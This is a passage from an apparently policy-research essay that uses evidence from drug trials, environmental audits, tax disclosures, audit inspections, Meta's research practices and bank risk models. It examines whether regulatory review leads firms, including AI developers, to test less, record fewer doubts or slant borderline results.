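In 1997 Congress tried rewarding companies for studying their drugs in children. *Pharmaceutical research in paediatric populations and the new EU Paediatric Legislation*, written from the industry's perspective, describes the process. The FDA chooses a drug that needs studying in children and sends the company a written request outlining the studies, which the company may decline. If the company submits the studies, it gets six more months of market exclusivity, during which generic versions can't compete with its drug.

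Companies conducted more than 300 studies under the program between 1998 and May 2008, leading to 148 label changes, according to *Recent developments and strategies in pediatric pharmacology research in the USA*. The reward doesn't depend on good results. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) examined four cancer drugs that had earned the reward, three of which had not won approval for use in children. The trials cost companies an average of $39 million per drug, while the extra exclusivity brought in an average of $309 million.

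The Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003 lets the FDA require studies in children for certain new drugs, but the agency often approves the adult use first and lets the pediatric studies follow. McGonigle, Naci and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA*, tracked 338 such studies for drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Of the 222 due by the end of 2024, companies had completed 55 percent, but only 24 percent by the original deadline. They had completed safety studies at about the same rate as the rest, finishing 39 of 70, 20 of them on time. Ten years after approval, companies should have completed 92 percent of the required studies but had completed about 60 percent.

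Once the FDA has approved a drug, the company has what it most wanted, and the agency's remaining powers are weak. *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act* (McGonigle and Bourgeois, 2025) found that 65 of 137 required studies ran late at some point. The FDA sent noncompliance letters about nine of them, and companies later completed two of the nine. The law lets the agency fine companies that fail to carry out required post-approval studies in adults, but not companies that fail to carry out required pediatric studies.

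*Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* offers a rough comparison for judging whether the threat of fines makes companies finish more of their adult studies. It covers 17 uses of cancer drugs for which the FDA had ordered or agreed to further clinical studies. After a median of seven and a half years, companies had met all of their obligations for 13 of the 17 uses, though they were late for eight of those 13. That is better than the pediatric record, but the sample is small, and the 13 include cases in which the FDA had released the company from an obligation. Cancer trials also differ from pediatric ones in too many ways for the comparison to show much about the effect of fines.

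One of McGonigle and colleagues' findings looks more like a sign that companies fear the result. New information took an average of 5.7 years to reach the label when a required study led to approval for children, and 8.3 years when the study found that the drug was unsafe or didn't help. Companies may have delayed trials that were going badly. But a disappointing trial can also take longer for innocent reasons, such as the need to follow up on an unclear result, and the FDA's public data include little information about why a study was late.

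### Audits that carry less risk

Many firms check whether their own factories obey environmental law. These self-audits can help a firm fix problems early, but they also create a written record of violations. The EPA does not routinely ask for audit reports because it believes that doing so could reduce "both the quantity and the quality of audits conducted."

Many states went further and passed laws to protect firms that audit themselves. Some laws grant privilege, which keeps audit reports out of legal proceedings. Others grant immunity, which waives penalties for violations that a firm finds, reports and corrects. *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing* (Guerrero and Innes, 2008) counts 26 states that had adopted one or both. Researchers could therefore compare firms in those states with firms elsewhere, which had more to fear from an audit.

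Khanna and Widyawati (2011), in *Fostering Regulatory Compliance*, made the most direct comparison. For a sample of S&P 500 companies, they jointly estimated whether a company audited itself and whether its facilities complied with the Clean Air Act. Neither privilege nor immunity had a statistically significant effect on auditing. Companies were more likely to audit if inspectors had visited them before, if they faced a greater threat of liability for contaminated sites, or if they were big enough to attract attention. Outside pressure seems to have encouraged firms to look for problems.

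Khanna and Widyawati also found that facilities were more likely to comply with the law if their companies audited, but less likely to if they were in states with privilege. Immunity made no significant difference to compliance, though this result may be fragile, since an earlier version of the research, Widyawati's *Role of Environmental Self-Auditing and Audit Policies in Regulatory Compliance* (2007), found that immunity significantly improved compliance.

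Guerrero and Innes reached nearly the opposite conclusion about privilege. They studied toxic emissions from 93 industries across the 50 states from 1989 to 2003. In their main estimates, privilege reduced emissions by 8 to 16 percent and complete immunity raised them by 5 to 12 percent. They think privilege encouraged firms to audit, while complete immunity protected firms so much that they had less reason to prevent violations. This is plausible, but they had no data on audits and inferred the auditing from the fall in pollution. The published version, *Self-Policing Statutes* (2013), also links privilege to lower pollution. The disagreement with Khanna and Widyawati may come partly from what each pair measured, because a factory can break a record-keeping rule without polluting more, and some increases in pollution are legal.

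Mary Evans, Lirong Liu and Sarah Stafford had better data on who audited. Michigan grants immunity only to facilities that file a notice before they start an audit, so the notices from 1998 to 2003 show which facilities planned one. Evans, Liu and Stafford (2012) recount in *Firm Decision-making Structure and Compliance with Environmental Regulations* that their 2011 study of Michigan facilities that generate hazardous waste found no significant effect of auditing on long-term compliance. Facilities with poor compliance records were also less likely to audit, which could be because firms avoid looking where they expect to find trouble or because badly run facilities neglect audits along with everything else.

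Later work by Evans, Liu and Stafford casts some doubt on the more optimistic result from the S&P 500 companies. *Standardization and the Impacts of Voluntary Program Participation* (2015) found that auditing seemed to improve compliance with clean air rules, but the effect was no longer significant after accounting for differences between the parent companies. Well-managed companies may simply be more likely both to audit and to comply.

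### Cost or fear?

A firm may skip a test because it is expensive or because the result could hurt the firm. A subsidy would address the first reason but do little about the second. In the previous section's worked example, the test was cheap, and the developer skipped it only because of what the reviewer would do with a bad result.

The evidence on chemicals doesn't separate fear of courts and regulators from other reasons not to test. According to figures Wagner cites, a cancer and birth-defect study cost between $300,000 and $700,000 per chemical in 1982. Customers had little reason to pay more for a tested chemical, and competitors could use the results for free. Staff sometimes also wrongly assumed that another part of the company had done the testing. A company with no fear of courts or regulators might well have skipped the tests too.

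In the National Research Council's survey, chemicals with annual production of more than a million pounds were no better tested than the others, although their makers could spread the cost over far more sales. This suggests that cost doesn't fully explain why firms didn't test more. It doesn't establish that they feared bad results, because a company has no reason to buy a test that brings it nothing, even if the test is cheap. Wagner acknowledged that apparently nobody had measured how liability rules affect testing for long-term harm.

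The 1997 reward for pediatric trials covered their cost but did not protect companies from bad results. Testing rose, so any fear of those results was not too great to overcome. But for the four cancer drugs, the reward was worth on average roughly eight times the cost of the trials, which could outweigh considerable fear as well. A program that only reimbursed companies for their trials would have been better evidence of how much fear of bad results reduces testing.

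The state audit laws come closer to isolating the effect of fear, because they reduced the legal risk of bad findings without changing the cost of an audit. If fear had been the main thing holding firms back, auditing should have risen, but Khanna and Widyawati found no significant rise. Their result deserves only moderate weight, because they knew whether a parent company had an audit program, but the laws varied by state and a large company may set one policy for all its factories. The state laws also couldn't stop the EPA from bringing a federal case, so some of the fear may have remained. Evans and colleagues' Michigan data can't show whether legal protection increases auditing, because every facility in the sample had the same protection.

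Audits also carry lower stakes than a test that decides whether a product can be sold. A factory that finds a violation usually has to fix it and may be fined. In the worked example, the prospect of a repair did not discourage testing. The audit studies are therefore better evidence about reviewers who order repairs than about reviewers who can end a project.

### What happens when the evidence is missing

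Before approval, drug companies run large adult trials, but after approval they finish little more than half of the pediatric studies they owe. The main difference is that a company can't sell the drug at all without the adult trials but can keep selling it without the pediatric studies. Cost and fear of a bad result don't explain the change well, because the adult trials usually cost more and a failure in them can end the whole project. Some of the delay surely comes from the difficulty of finding enough sick children to take part, but companies completed hundreds of pediatric studies when the 1997 reward gave them a good reason to.

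The chemical survey and the weak response to the FDA's 1994 rule suggest the same. Firms tested when a lack of evidence would keep them off the market or make them lose a large reward, and tested much less when it had no such consequence. A veto seems to discourage testing mainly when an untested product can go ahead. S.5061, the Senate bill on testing by the National Security Agency, has a default much like that of the chemical law before 2016. But the bill has no veto, so a developer would have less to fear from a bad result than a chemical company did.

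The missing-evidence rule explains much less about the quality of testing. The National Research Council estimated that even among drugs, fewer than one in five had enough data for a full health assessment. It also judged 57 of the 170 tests it reviewed on ordinary commercial chemicals inadequate. A law that kept untested AI models off the market would probably get developers to run the required tests, but the reviewer would still have to check how hard they had tried to find a problem.

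## Do firms write less down when a reviewer can act on it?

A developer that tests its model thoroughly may still not record its doubts about the result. Researchers can rarely measure this because they can't see doubts that nobody wrote down. Some of the best evidence comes from American corporate tax, where one researcher could compare the doubts companies recorded with the tax savings they claimed.

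### Doubtful tax positions

Companies often claim deductions or credits that the tax authority might reject. Since 2007, American accounting rules have required them to assess each of these uncertain positions and, where necessary, record a reserve in their accounts for tax they may have to pay later. If a deduction saves a company $10 million in tax, the company must reserve the full $10 million if it sees a 45 percent chance that the deduction would survive a challenge, but nothing if it sees a 55 percent chance of keeping the whole amount. When it estimates these chances, it must assume that the authority will find the position and know all the relevant facts.

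At first, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) could learn little from these reserves because companies published only a total that mixed federal, state and foreign taxes. Starting with the 2010 tax year, the IRS required companies with at least $100 million in assets to file Schedule UTP, a confidential list of the federal positions behind their reserves. On the original form, companies described each position in a few sentences and ranked the positions by size, without giving dollar amounts. The IRS extended the requirement to smaller companies in 2012 and again in 2014.

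A position with no reserve stays off the list, except in the rare case that the company expects to defend it in court. A company could therefore avoid listing a position by giving up the tax saving, or by continuing to claim it without holding a reserve. The second option would require convincing its outside auditor that the position was sound.

*Unintended Consequences of Linking Tax Return Disclosures to Financial Reporting* (Towery, 2017) tested whether companies gave up doubtful tax positions or only recorded smaller reserves for them. Earlier researchers had seen reserves fall but couldn't see how much federal tax each company paid. Towery matched confidential tax returns with public accounts for 2007 to 2011, and compared companies large enough to file the schedule with smaller ones, before and after it took effect. Companies that gave up doubtful positions should have paid more federal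 tax. Reserves fell, but companies claimed as many tax benefits as before. The fall was concentrated among multinationals and companies that had held large reserves.

Towery's 2014 summary of the research adds that companies under continual IRS audit cut their reserves more than others. They had the most to fear from the list because the IRS had already committed staff to examining their returns. Honaker and Sharma (2017), in *Does Schedule UTP Have Uniform Long-Run Effects on Corporate Tax Planning?*, found a similar pattern through 2013, in which companies reported smaller uncertain tax benefits but paid tax at the same rate.

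In early results covering 5,121 company-years, the large companies' tax payments fell relative to those of the smaller ones, according to the slides in Rupert, Towery and Duxbury's *Tax Uncertainty and Corporation Compliance* (2014). Matt Smith, a Treasury official who commented on the work, asked whether this was a mechanical result of how lower reserves affected reported income. Smith also suggested comparing companies just above and just below the $100 million line, to reduce the chance that other differences between large and small companies explained the result.

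A smaller reserve can also be more accurate. Manlove (2025), in *The Effect of Increased Private Tax Disclosure on the Relevance of Reserves*, notes that companies used to reserve far more than they paid. Before the schedule, only 24 to 48 percent of reserves led to settlements with tax authorities. Manlove found that this share then rose by 21 to 28 percent relative to its average. Settlements did not grow, so the change came from smaller reserves, and Manlove found no sign that reserves had become too small. Wu (2022), in *Do Private Tax Disclosures Affect the Quality of Public Financial Reporting?*, also found that companies went from holding too much in reserve to holding about enough.

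On this reading, companies may have written more because they expected review. In *Tax audits and the policing of corporate taxes* (Seidman, Sinha and Stomberg, 2025), tax executives say they compile documentation to get fair treatment in audits. Manlove cites an earlier version of these interviews, in which executives expected the IRS to examine every position on the list, so they strengthened their files. If better research honestly raises a deduction's chance of surviving from 45 to 55 percent, the company no longer needs the reserve.

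However, settlements are an imperfect test of accuracy, because the IRS never finds some doubtful positions. Suppose a company holds $10 million in reserve for each of four positions, and the IRS finds one and collects $10 million. A quarter of the reserves then lead to a settlement. If the company had held no reserves for two positions it expected the IRS to miss, half would have. Its reserves would look more accurate, even though it had broken the rule against counting on not being caught. Manlove found the improvement concentrated among multinationals and companies with a low chance of an audit. Manlove argues that the IRS learned most about these companies from the schedule, but companies with a low chance of an audit could also most easily get away with dropping a reserve.

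Some companies probably improved their files while others recorded fewer doubts, and we can't tell from the data how many did each. Either way, companies changed what they recorded much more than what they claimed. Researchers also disagree about the effect on public disclosure. Bozanic, Hoopes, Thornock and colleagues found in *IRS Attention* (2017) that companies published more about their taxes after the schedule took effect, while Harding found in a 2017 dissertation that they cut the optional parts of their disclosures about uncertain positions.

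The IRS gained little from the list in any case. Its draft schedule had asked for the size of each reserve, the most tax that could be at stake and the reasons for the company's uncertainty, but the agency dropped these items after public objections. For *The Uncertain Tax Position Statement Does Not Contain Sufficient Information* (2018), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) interviewed 21 IRS employees, and 19 said the schedule contained too little information to judge whether an issue was big enough to examine. Examiners reported that, even without the schedule, they would have selected 81 percent of the issues they examined.

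There was also no penalty for not filing. If a company filed a blank schedule or none, examiners could ask only for confirmation that it had nothing to disclose. Rupert and colleagues report that about 15 percent of the corporations that met the asset threshold filed a schedule in 2010, but they could not tell which of the rest had nothing to list and which broke the rule.

A law that required AI developers to report every model their staff believed to be near a capability threshold would have a similar weakness, because the duty would depend on the developer's own recorded judgment. Staff could avoid reporting a model by never stating in writing that they believed it was near the threshold. A duty to report every test would be harder to avoid this way.

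### Admitting weak controls

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after several large accounting scandals, requires managers of public companies to report each year on their internal controls, the systems that keep a company's accounts accurate. They must disclose any material weakness, a flaw that leaves a reasonable possibility of a significant error in the accounts. At many companies, an outside auditor must also assess the controls.

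Rice and Weber (*How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, 2012) studied unreported weaknesses by looking at companies that later had to correct, or restate, their published accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Every company in the sample therefore had a weakness when it published the wrong figures. According to Rice and Weber's summary (2011), only 32.4 percent reported the weakness at the time, and the share fell over the years. The others reported that their controls were effective.

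Companies that needed outside capital were less likely to report a weakness, as were larger companies and those that paid their auditors more for non-audit services. Companies that had recently changed managers or auditors were more likely to report one, perhaps because newcomers could blame their predecessors. Rice and Weber caution that the results may not apply to companies whose weaknesses never led to a restatement.

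*Does SOX 404 Have Teeth?* (2015), which they wrote with Biyu Wu, examines what happened to companies that had not disclosed their weaknesses. According to the American Accounting Association's summary, *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, 134 of the 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010 had reported a weakness beforehand. Another 314 admitted one only when they restated. After a restatement, the companies that had reported a weakness beforehand did no better than the others on any of four outcomes, and usually did worse.

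| What happened after the restatement | How much more likely if the company had given a warning |
|---|---|
| Enforcement action by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | About 6% |
| Class-action lawsuit | 5–10% |
| Replacement of the chief executive or finance chief | 15–26% |
| Change of auditor | 6–9% |

Rice, Weber and Wu think the warning itself may explain this. Managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it, so a case against them is easier to win. Chemical companies had a similar reason not to study their products.

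The companies that gave a warning may also simply have had worse problems. Rice, Weber and Wu adjusted for the size and length of the errors and for the stock market's reaction, but a company's files may contain a lot that these measures miss. *Material weakness disclosures and restatement announcements* (He, Sarath and Wans, 2019) reached a milder conclusion. Among companies that disclosed a weakness at some point, those that did so before the restatement were as likely to be sued as those that waited, but the suits against them were more likely to be dismissed and their settlements were much smaller. Their share prices, however, fell further when they restated. An early admission could therefore save a company money in litigation, though a manager worried about the share price or keeping their job might still prefer to wait.

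Many material weaknesses probably went unreported because auditors' testing missed them, not because anyone deliberately concealed them. In *Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka used confidential data from audit inspections and found that auditors often failed to identify the controls they should have checked.

Auditors may also have a commercial reason not to search hard for problems. Elizabeth Cowle and Stephen Rowe studied 358 American audit firms over 13 years and found that those that reported material weaknesses became less attractive to clients, according to CFO's *Don't Make Me Look Bad*. The six AI developers that signed the White House accord will likewise choose and pay their own auditors, so an auditor known for finding fault might have trouble winning their business.

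### When inspectors check the auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created a reviewer for audit firms, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Its inspectors select some of a firm's audits and read the work papers, the auditor's record of what it checked and found. They can't stop a firm from issuing an audit opinion, but the board can fine the firm or bar it from auditing public companies. Auditors have a duty to document their work, so missing records can count against them. A firm that did a poor audit therefore has little to gain from leaving work undocumented and may be tempted to add records later.

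Partners and staff at Deloitte's Brazilian firm altered work papers from an audit of the airline Gol before PCAOB inspectors read them, then gave false documents and testimony to investigators. In December 2016, the firm agreed to pay $8 million, and the PCAOB also penalized 12 of the firm's former partners and employees.

After poor inspection results in earlier years, KPMG hired people from the PCAOB, and senior staff obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. KPMG personnel then reviewed and revised work papers for some of those audits after the firm had issued its opinions. KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle a case that also covered cheating on internal training exams. Without the lists, KPMG would have had to improve its audits generally or revise many more files.

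Scandals like these show that review can lead firms to falsify records, but they don't show how often it does or whether audits get worse overall. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) gives better evidence on the second question. Foreign companies listed in the United States often use auditors in their home countries, and some governments did not let PCAOB inspectors in. Lamoreaux compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might not survive and reported more material weaknesses, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating earnings.

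*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) found that auditors also responded to criticism. When inspectors reported more deficiencies in audits of internal controls, auditors issued more adverse opinions on their clients' controls. Those opinions went to clients that deserved them, so the auditors weren't just protecting themselves by criticizing everyone. Audit fees also rose, which fits with auditors doing more work.

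These studies are fairly strong evidence that review by a body with real powers doesn't generally make firms record less. But auditors have less reason than AI developers to leave problems out of their records. A weakness that an auditor records mostly embarrasses the client, at least at first, and inspectors may treat the entry as a sign of good work, whereas an AI developer that records a danger in its own model may have to delay the release.

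### Research on young users at Meta

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is a closer match in one respect, because its staff were studying the harm its products might do. In 2021, a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked internal research that included findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls, and lawsuits and hearings followed.

In September 2025, the Washington Post reported on documents that current and former Meta employees had given to Congress. The employees said that Meta changed its rules for research on sensitive topics soon after the leak. They said the company suggested that researchers describe their findings in vaguer terms and involve lawyers in such studies, so that attorney-client privilege would protect the communications. Jason Sattizahn, a former researcher on Meta's virtual reality products, described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that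 adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother. Sattizahn said a manager ordered the recording deleted.

Meta replied that the employees had picked a few examples to fit a false story. It said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including the safety of young people, in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022. To explain the deleted recording, it cited privacy rules that require companies to delete information collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent.

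Court evidence was consistent with the employees' account. In October 2025, a judge in Washington, DC, ruled that Meta could not use privilege to withhold certain messages in which its lawyers had advised researchers to limit or remove findings about harm to teenagers. The judge found that the lawyers gave this advice to reduce the company's legal exposure. Meta disagreed with the ruling, described the exchanges as ordinary legal advice and said nobody had deleted any research findings.

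The next month, newly public filings in another case described a 2020 study in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. The plaintiffs accused Meta of burying the study. Meta said it had stopped the work because the method was flawed. The study came before Haugen's leak, so the rules on research that followed the leak can't explain why it ended.

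The pressure on Meta came from lawsuits and publicity, and no outside body could block the products the researchers were studying. The case is therefore evidence about what companies may do when internal research could hurt them, and AI developers face the same pressure even without an external veto. A veto could add to that pressure, especially if documents given to the reviewer could later be used in court.

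### Missing, privileged and altered records

A company can keep its doubts from a reviewer by leaving them unwritten, by putting them in documents protected by legal privilege, or by changing the record afterwards. Each method affects the company's own safety work differently.

Leaving a doubt unwritten is easy and often legal, but it can hurt the company later. If the engineer in the first section's biology example mentions the hunch about the unfinished test only over lunch, colleagues can't check the reasoning, and the team testing the next model may repeat the mistake after the engineer has left. The company may want to act on the warning but no longer know about it. In the tax example, a company that drops a justified reserve loses a reminder that it may owe the money.

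Privilege lets a company write frankly and keep what it has written. It mainly protects legal advice and documents prepared for litigation. It doesn't generally protect the underlying facts, so a lawyer's memo about a test might be privileged while the test score is not. The IRS allowed for frank analysis when it introduced Schedule UTP, the form on which companies report uncertain tax positions. According to TIGTA, examiners may ask for the facts of a position but not for the company's analysis of its weaknesses. Grant Thornton's *IRS releases final Schedule UTP and instructions for 2022* notes that the agency still won't treat a company as having waived privilege just because it showed a document to its financial auditor.

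Such promises can make frank analysis safer, but advisers watch them closely. When the IRS proposed asking for more detail in 2022, including the dollar amount of each reserve, Mayer Brown (2022) objected that companies would be "confessing all of the legal authorities that would support the IRS." The firm also questioned whether the agency would keep its policy of not requesting companies' working papers.

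For safety work, the main drawback of privilege is that protected documents have to stay confidential. A warning that circulates only among lawyers and a few executives may never reach the engineers who could fix the problem. Lawyers may also influence which questions researchers ask and how they describe the answers, as the employees said happened at Meta. The resulting record may be a poor guide to what the researchers found.

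Altering a record does the most damage, because people inside the company will rely on it too. Audit teams often plan their work from the previous year's papers. If those papers describe checks that nobody carried out, the new team may skip the same checks because it believes the controls worked last year. An AI developer that lowered a score in a test log would have the same problem. Staff designing safeguards for the next model would start from the false score and have no reason to test again, whereas a missing score would give them one.

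## Do firms report borderline results favorably?

A company can keep complete and accurate records and still give its reviewer the most flattering interpretation of them. Outsiders can rarely tell, because they don't know what an unbiased interpretation would have been. Banks are an exception because they estimate their risks numerically, regulators act on those estimates, and later losses show how accurate they were.

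### Banks that measure their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its business with capital, mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Capital is expensive, so banks usually want to hold less of it than regulators would like. The international Basel rules require more capital for riskier assets. They have let large banks measure the risk with their own statistical models since the late 1990s for trading and since 2007 for loans. A supervisor must approve each model, but the bank designs it, chooses the data and assumptions, and runs it.

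Like a bank, an AI developer that tests its own model can choose among several methods that experts would accept, and it is worse off if its risk estimate comes out too high. Banks have less to lose, though. A bank that reports more risk generally has to hold more capital, but it can still make the trade or the loan, whereas a developer under a veto might not be able to release its model at all. Banks also make thousands of estimates, so researchers can detect a small bias that they couldn't detect in the few tests run on a single AI model.

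### Trading losses

For trading, the central measure is value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only one trading day in 100. Suppose a bank's true value at risk is $100 million. Under the rules, the bank must multiply this by the square root of 10, to cover ten days, and then by at least 3, so it needs about $949 million in capital. If it reports $80 million, it needs only $759 million.

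To discourage this, regulators count the days on which a bank's losses exceed the figure it reported. A bank with four or fewer of these exceptions in a year is in the green zone and keeps the multiplier of 3. With five to nine, it enters the yellow zone, where the multiplier rises and the bank must show that its model is sound. With ten or more, it enters the red zone, where the multiplier is 4 and the regulator may stop the bank from using its own model.

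The penalty is weaker than it looks. If daily losses follow a bell curve, the bank that reported $80 million can expect about eight exceptions in 250 trading days. Eight exceptions raise the multiplier to 3.75, and 3.75 × 80 equals 3 × 100. As long as the bank keeps reporting $80 million, the penalty only raises its capital requirement to what an honest report would have required from the start. Until the penalty applies, the bank holds $190 million less capital than an honest report would have required. The extra scrutiny is a real drawback, but a bank that badly needs capital now may accept it.

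Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, tested whether banks make this trade. They collected the reported value at risk and the exceptions of 16 large American, Canadian and European commercial banks from 2002 to 2013. A good model should produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter, however much risk the bank takes, because a bank that takes more risk should also report a higher value at risk. The banks averaged 0.09 exceptions a quarter before the financial crisis and 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, although their average over the whole sample, 0.54, was close to the expected rate.

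A crisis surprises every bank, so a rise in exceptions doesn't by itself show bias. Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) lower, it had 1.17 more exceptions in the following quarter. They estimate that such a bank understated its risk by roughly 20 percent. The effect was stronger for banks with large trading businesses. It was also stronger for banks whose share price had just fallen and in the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, so banks' figures were least reliable during periods of stress, when supervisors needed them most.

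Some banks might have had poor models that failed while their capital was falling. To address this, Begley and colleagues compared banks on either side of the line between the green and yellow zones. A bank below the line has a strong reason to report cautiously and stay there, while one already over it has less to lose from another exception. Banks that could expect to stay in the green zone averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 2.38 for those heading for the yellow zone. The gap was nearly as large among banks close to the line, whose models were probably of similar quality. However, the yellow group contained only 24 observations. Banks also reach it because their models have recently failed, and some of those models may simply have kept failing.

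### Different estimates for the same borrower

Loans allow a more direct comparison because several banks may lend to the same firm. Each bank estimates the probability that the firm will default within a year. This probability depends on the firm, not on the terms of the loan, so the banks should arrive at similar estimates.

Germany introduced the new rules in stages. A large bank moved its loan portfolios to the model-based system one at a time, as supervisors approved the models. For several years, the capital requirement therefore depended on the bank's own estimates for only some of its loans. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used records of German corporate loans from 2008 to 2012 to compare the two kinds. For the same firm in the same year, estimates were 22 to 29 percent lower when they determined the bank's capital requirement. For a typical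 firm, this reduced the capital required by 12.5 to 17.5 percent.

The lower estimates were also wrong. In every year of the study, firms defaulted on loans under the model-based system more often than the banks had predicted. On the other loans, the predictions were about right or slightly too pessimistic. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the model-based loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent. Banks charged at least as much interest on these loans as on the others, which suggests that the people who set the rates had a fairly good idea of the risk.

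When an existing loan moved to the new system, the bank's estimate didn't change significantly, so the data don't support the idea that someone at the bank typed in a lower number. But the errors were larger for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Behn and colleagues think banks' incentives changed, and that models which had worked well became less accurate once capital depended on them. For example, loan officers could have become slower to enter unfavorable impressions of a firm's management, which some models use alongside the firm's accounts. The final estimate could then have been too low without anyone lying or even being aware of the error.

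The supervisors had also examined each model before approving it, required banks to have used it internally for at least three years, and delayed approval of models they found unsatisfactory. Many people would want an AI reviewer to do the same. The approved models were better than the others at distinguishing firms that would default from firms that wouldn't, but they underestimated the general level of risk. Behn and colleagues, who published the work in 2022, concluded that sophisticated rules can have undesired effects where strategic misbehavior is hard to detect.

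American regulators collect data on large loans that several banks share, so they can compare the banks' estimates of the probability of default for the same loan in the same quarter. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, used the estimates of 15 banks from 2010 to 2013. One bank's estimates were on average 25 percent below the median for the same loans, and another's were 69 percent above it. Banks with less capital tended to give lower estimates. When a bank's main capital ratio was one percentage point lower, its estimates were on average 0.07 percentage points lower, on loans with a median default probability of 0.7 percent.

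To check whether banks with little capital were just more optimistic than their competitors, Plosser and Santos followed the same banks over time. A bank's risk estimates still fell when its capital did. The link was also weaker for publicly traded borrowers, where more public information leaves less room for judgment. An optimistic bank should be optimistic about those borrowers too. The estimates of banks with little capital also explained less of the variation in the interest rates they charged, as if the banks had set rates using information they left out of the estimates. The published article, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), reached the same conclusions.

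Unlike the German study, the American one compares banks' estimates with each other and not with actual defaults, so it can't show which bank was right. Some of the 15 banks were also still in a trial period, when their estimates didn't yet affect their capital requirements, so the study could understate the bias under the full rules.

### The London Whale

Statistics like these rarely show how people inside a bank arrive at a lower number, but a 2013 US Senate subcommittee report, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, describes one case in detail. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its spare deposits, had a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. Other traders nicknamed one of the people who ran it the London Whale because of the size of the trades. The portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012.

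In January of that year, the office exceeded its limit on value at risk and pushed the whole bank over its limit for several days. The office was already developing a new model and hurried it through internal approval. By the end of the month, the new model had cut the office's reported value at risk from $132 million to $66 million. The traders were back within their limit without selling anything, and the portfolio tripled in size between the start of the year and the end of March.

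The staff who wanted to replace the old model believed it was too cautious, and they may have been right. But the new one depended on figures that someone had to copy by hand between spreadsheets, and the bank's own investigation later found a formula that divided by a sum instead of an average, which lowered the result. In May the bank went back to the old model. It then announced that the office's average value at risk for the first quarter had been $129 million, not the $67 million it had published a month earlier.

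The traders also changed how they valued their positions. For a contract that is rarely traded, dealers quote a range of prices, and the office had normally used a price near the middle. As losses grew, the traders began picking prices nearer the favorable end. Most of these prices were still inside the quoted range, so each could be defended on its own, but by mid-March they had together hidden about $432 million in losses. An internal review in May accepted the valuations. In July, after finding evidence that the traders had not valued the positions in good faith, the bank reduced its published first-quarter profit by $459 million.

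JPMorgan's main supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), had about 65 examiners working at the bank. The subcommittee found that the bank had left data on the portfolio out of its routine reports to the OCC and had not told the agency when the portfolio grew tenfold in 2011. Some monthly reports on the investment office stopped arriving in early 2012. When examiners asked questions that spring, the bank reassured them and gave them totals that didn't show the portfolio separately.

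The subcommittee also criticized the OCC for tolerating the bank's resistance to requests for detailed trading data, not investigating repeated breaches of risk limits, and failing to notice that the monthly reports were missing. The OCC could therefore have obtained much of what it needed. Its examiners had the legal power and were already on site, but they didn't know to ask about this portfolio.

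### Supervisors who demand corrections

Tougher supervisors might get worse information if their power over banks mainly led banks to slant their reports. In *Do Strict Regulators Increase the Transparency of Banks?* (2019), Anna Costello, João Granja and Joseph Weber examined how supervisors affect banks' reporting. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered American banks. Earlier researchers had found that state examiners gave the same banks better ratings than federal examiners did, and that the gap was wider in some states than in others. The paper used this gap to measure how lenient each state's supervision was.

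Banks under stricter supervisors were more likely to correct financial reports they had already filed, and in particular to lower the income they had reported. Banks have little reason to volunteer such corrections, so the supervisors probably insisted on them. This is good evidence that strict supervision can get overly favorable reports corrected.

It is weaker evidence of how honest the original reports were. Stricter supervisors could find more errors even if their banks made just as many as other banks. They also mostly catch errors that an examiner can demonstrate from the files, such as a loan that the bank should have written down. It would be much harder to prove that a 0.3 percent chance of default should have been 0.4 percent.

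### Drug trials near the significance line

In medicine, statistical significance is often what matters most about a result. A result is usually called significant if there would be less than a 5 percent chance of seeing one at least as extreme when the drug has no effect. A z-score measures how many standard errors the result is from zero, and a score of 1.96 or more is significant. A drug company normally needs significant results from large, late-stage trials to get the FDA's approval, so a z-score of 1.9 may be far less useful to it than one of 2.0.

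If researchers reported every trial as planned, a graph of many trials' z-scores should pass smoothly through 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance, because there is no natural reason for 2.0 to be much more common than 1.9. If researchers instead turn near misses into significant results, by dropping a few patients with unfavorable results or trying another statistical method, there will be too few results just below 1.96 and too many just above it. Hiding near misses would also leave a jump at the threshold, but without the excess of results above it.

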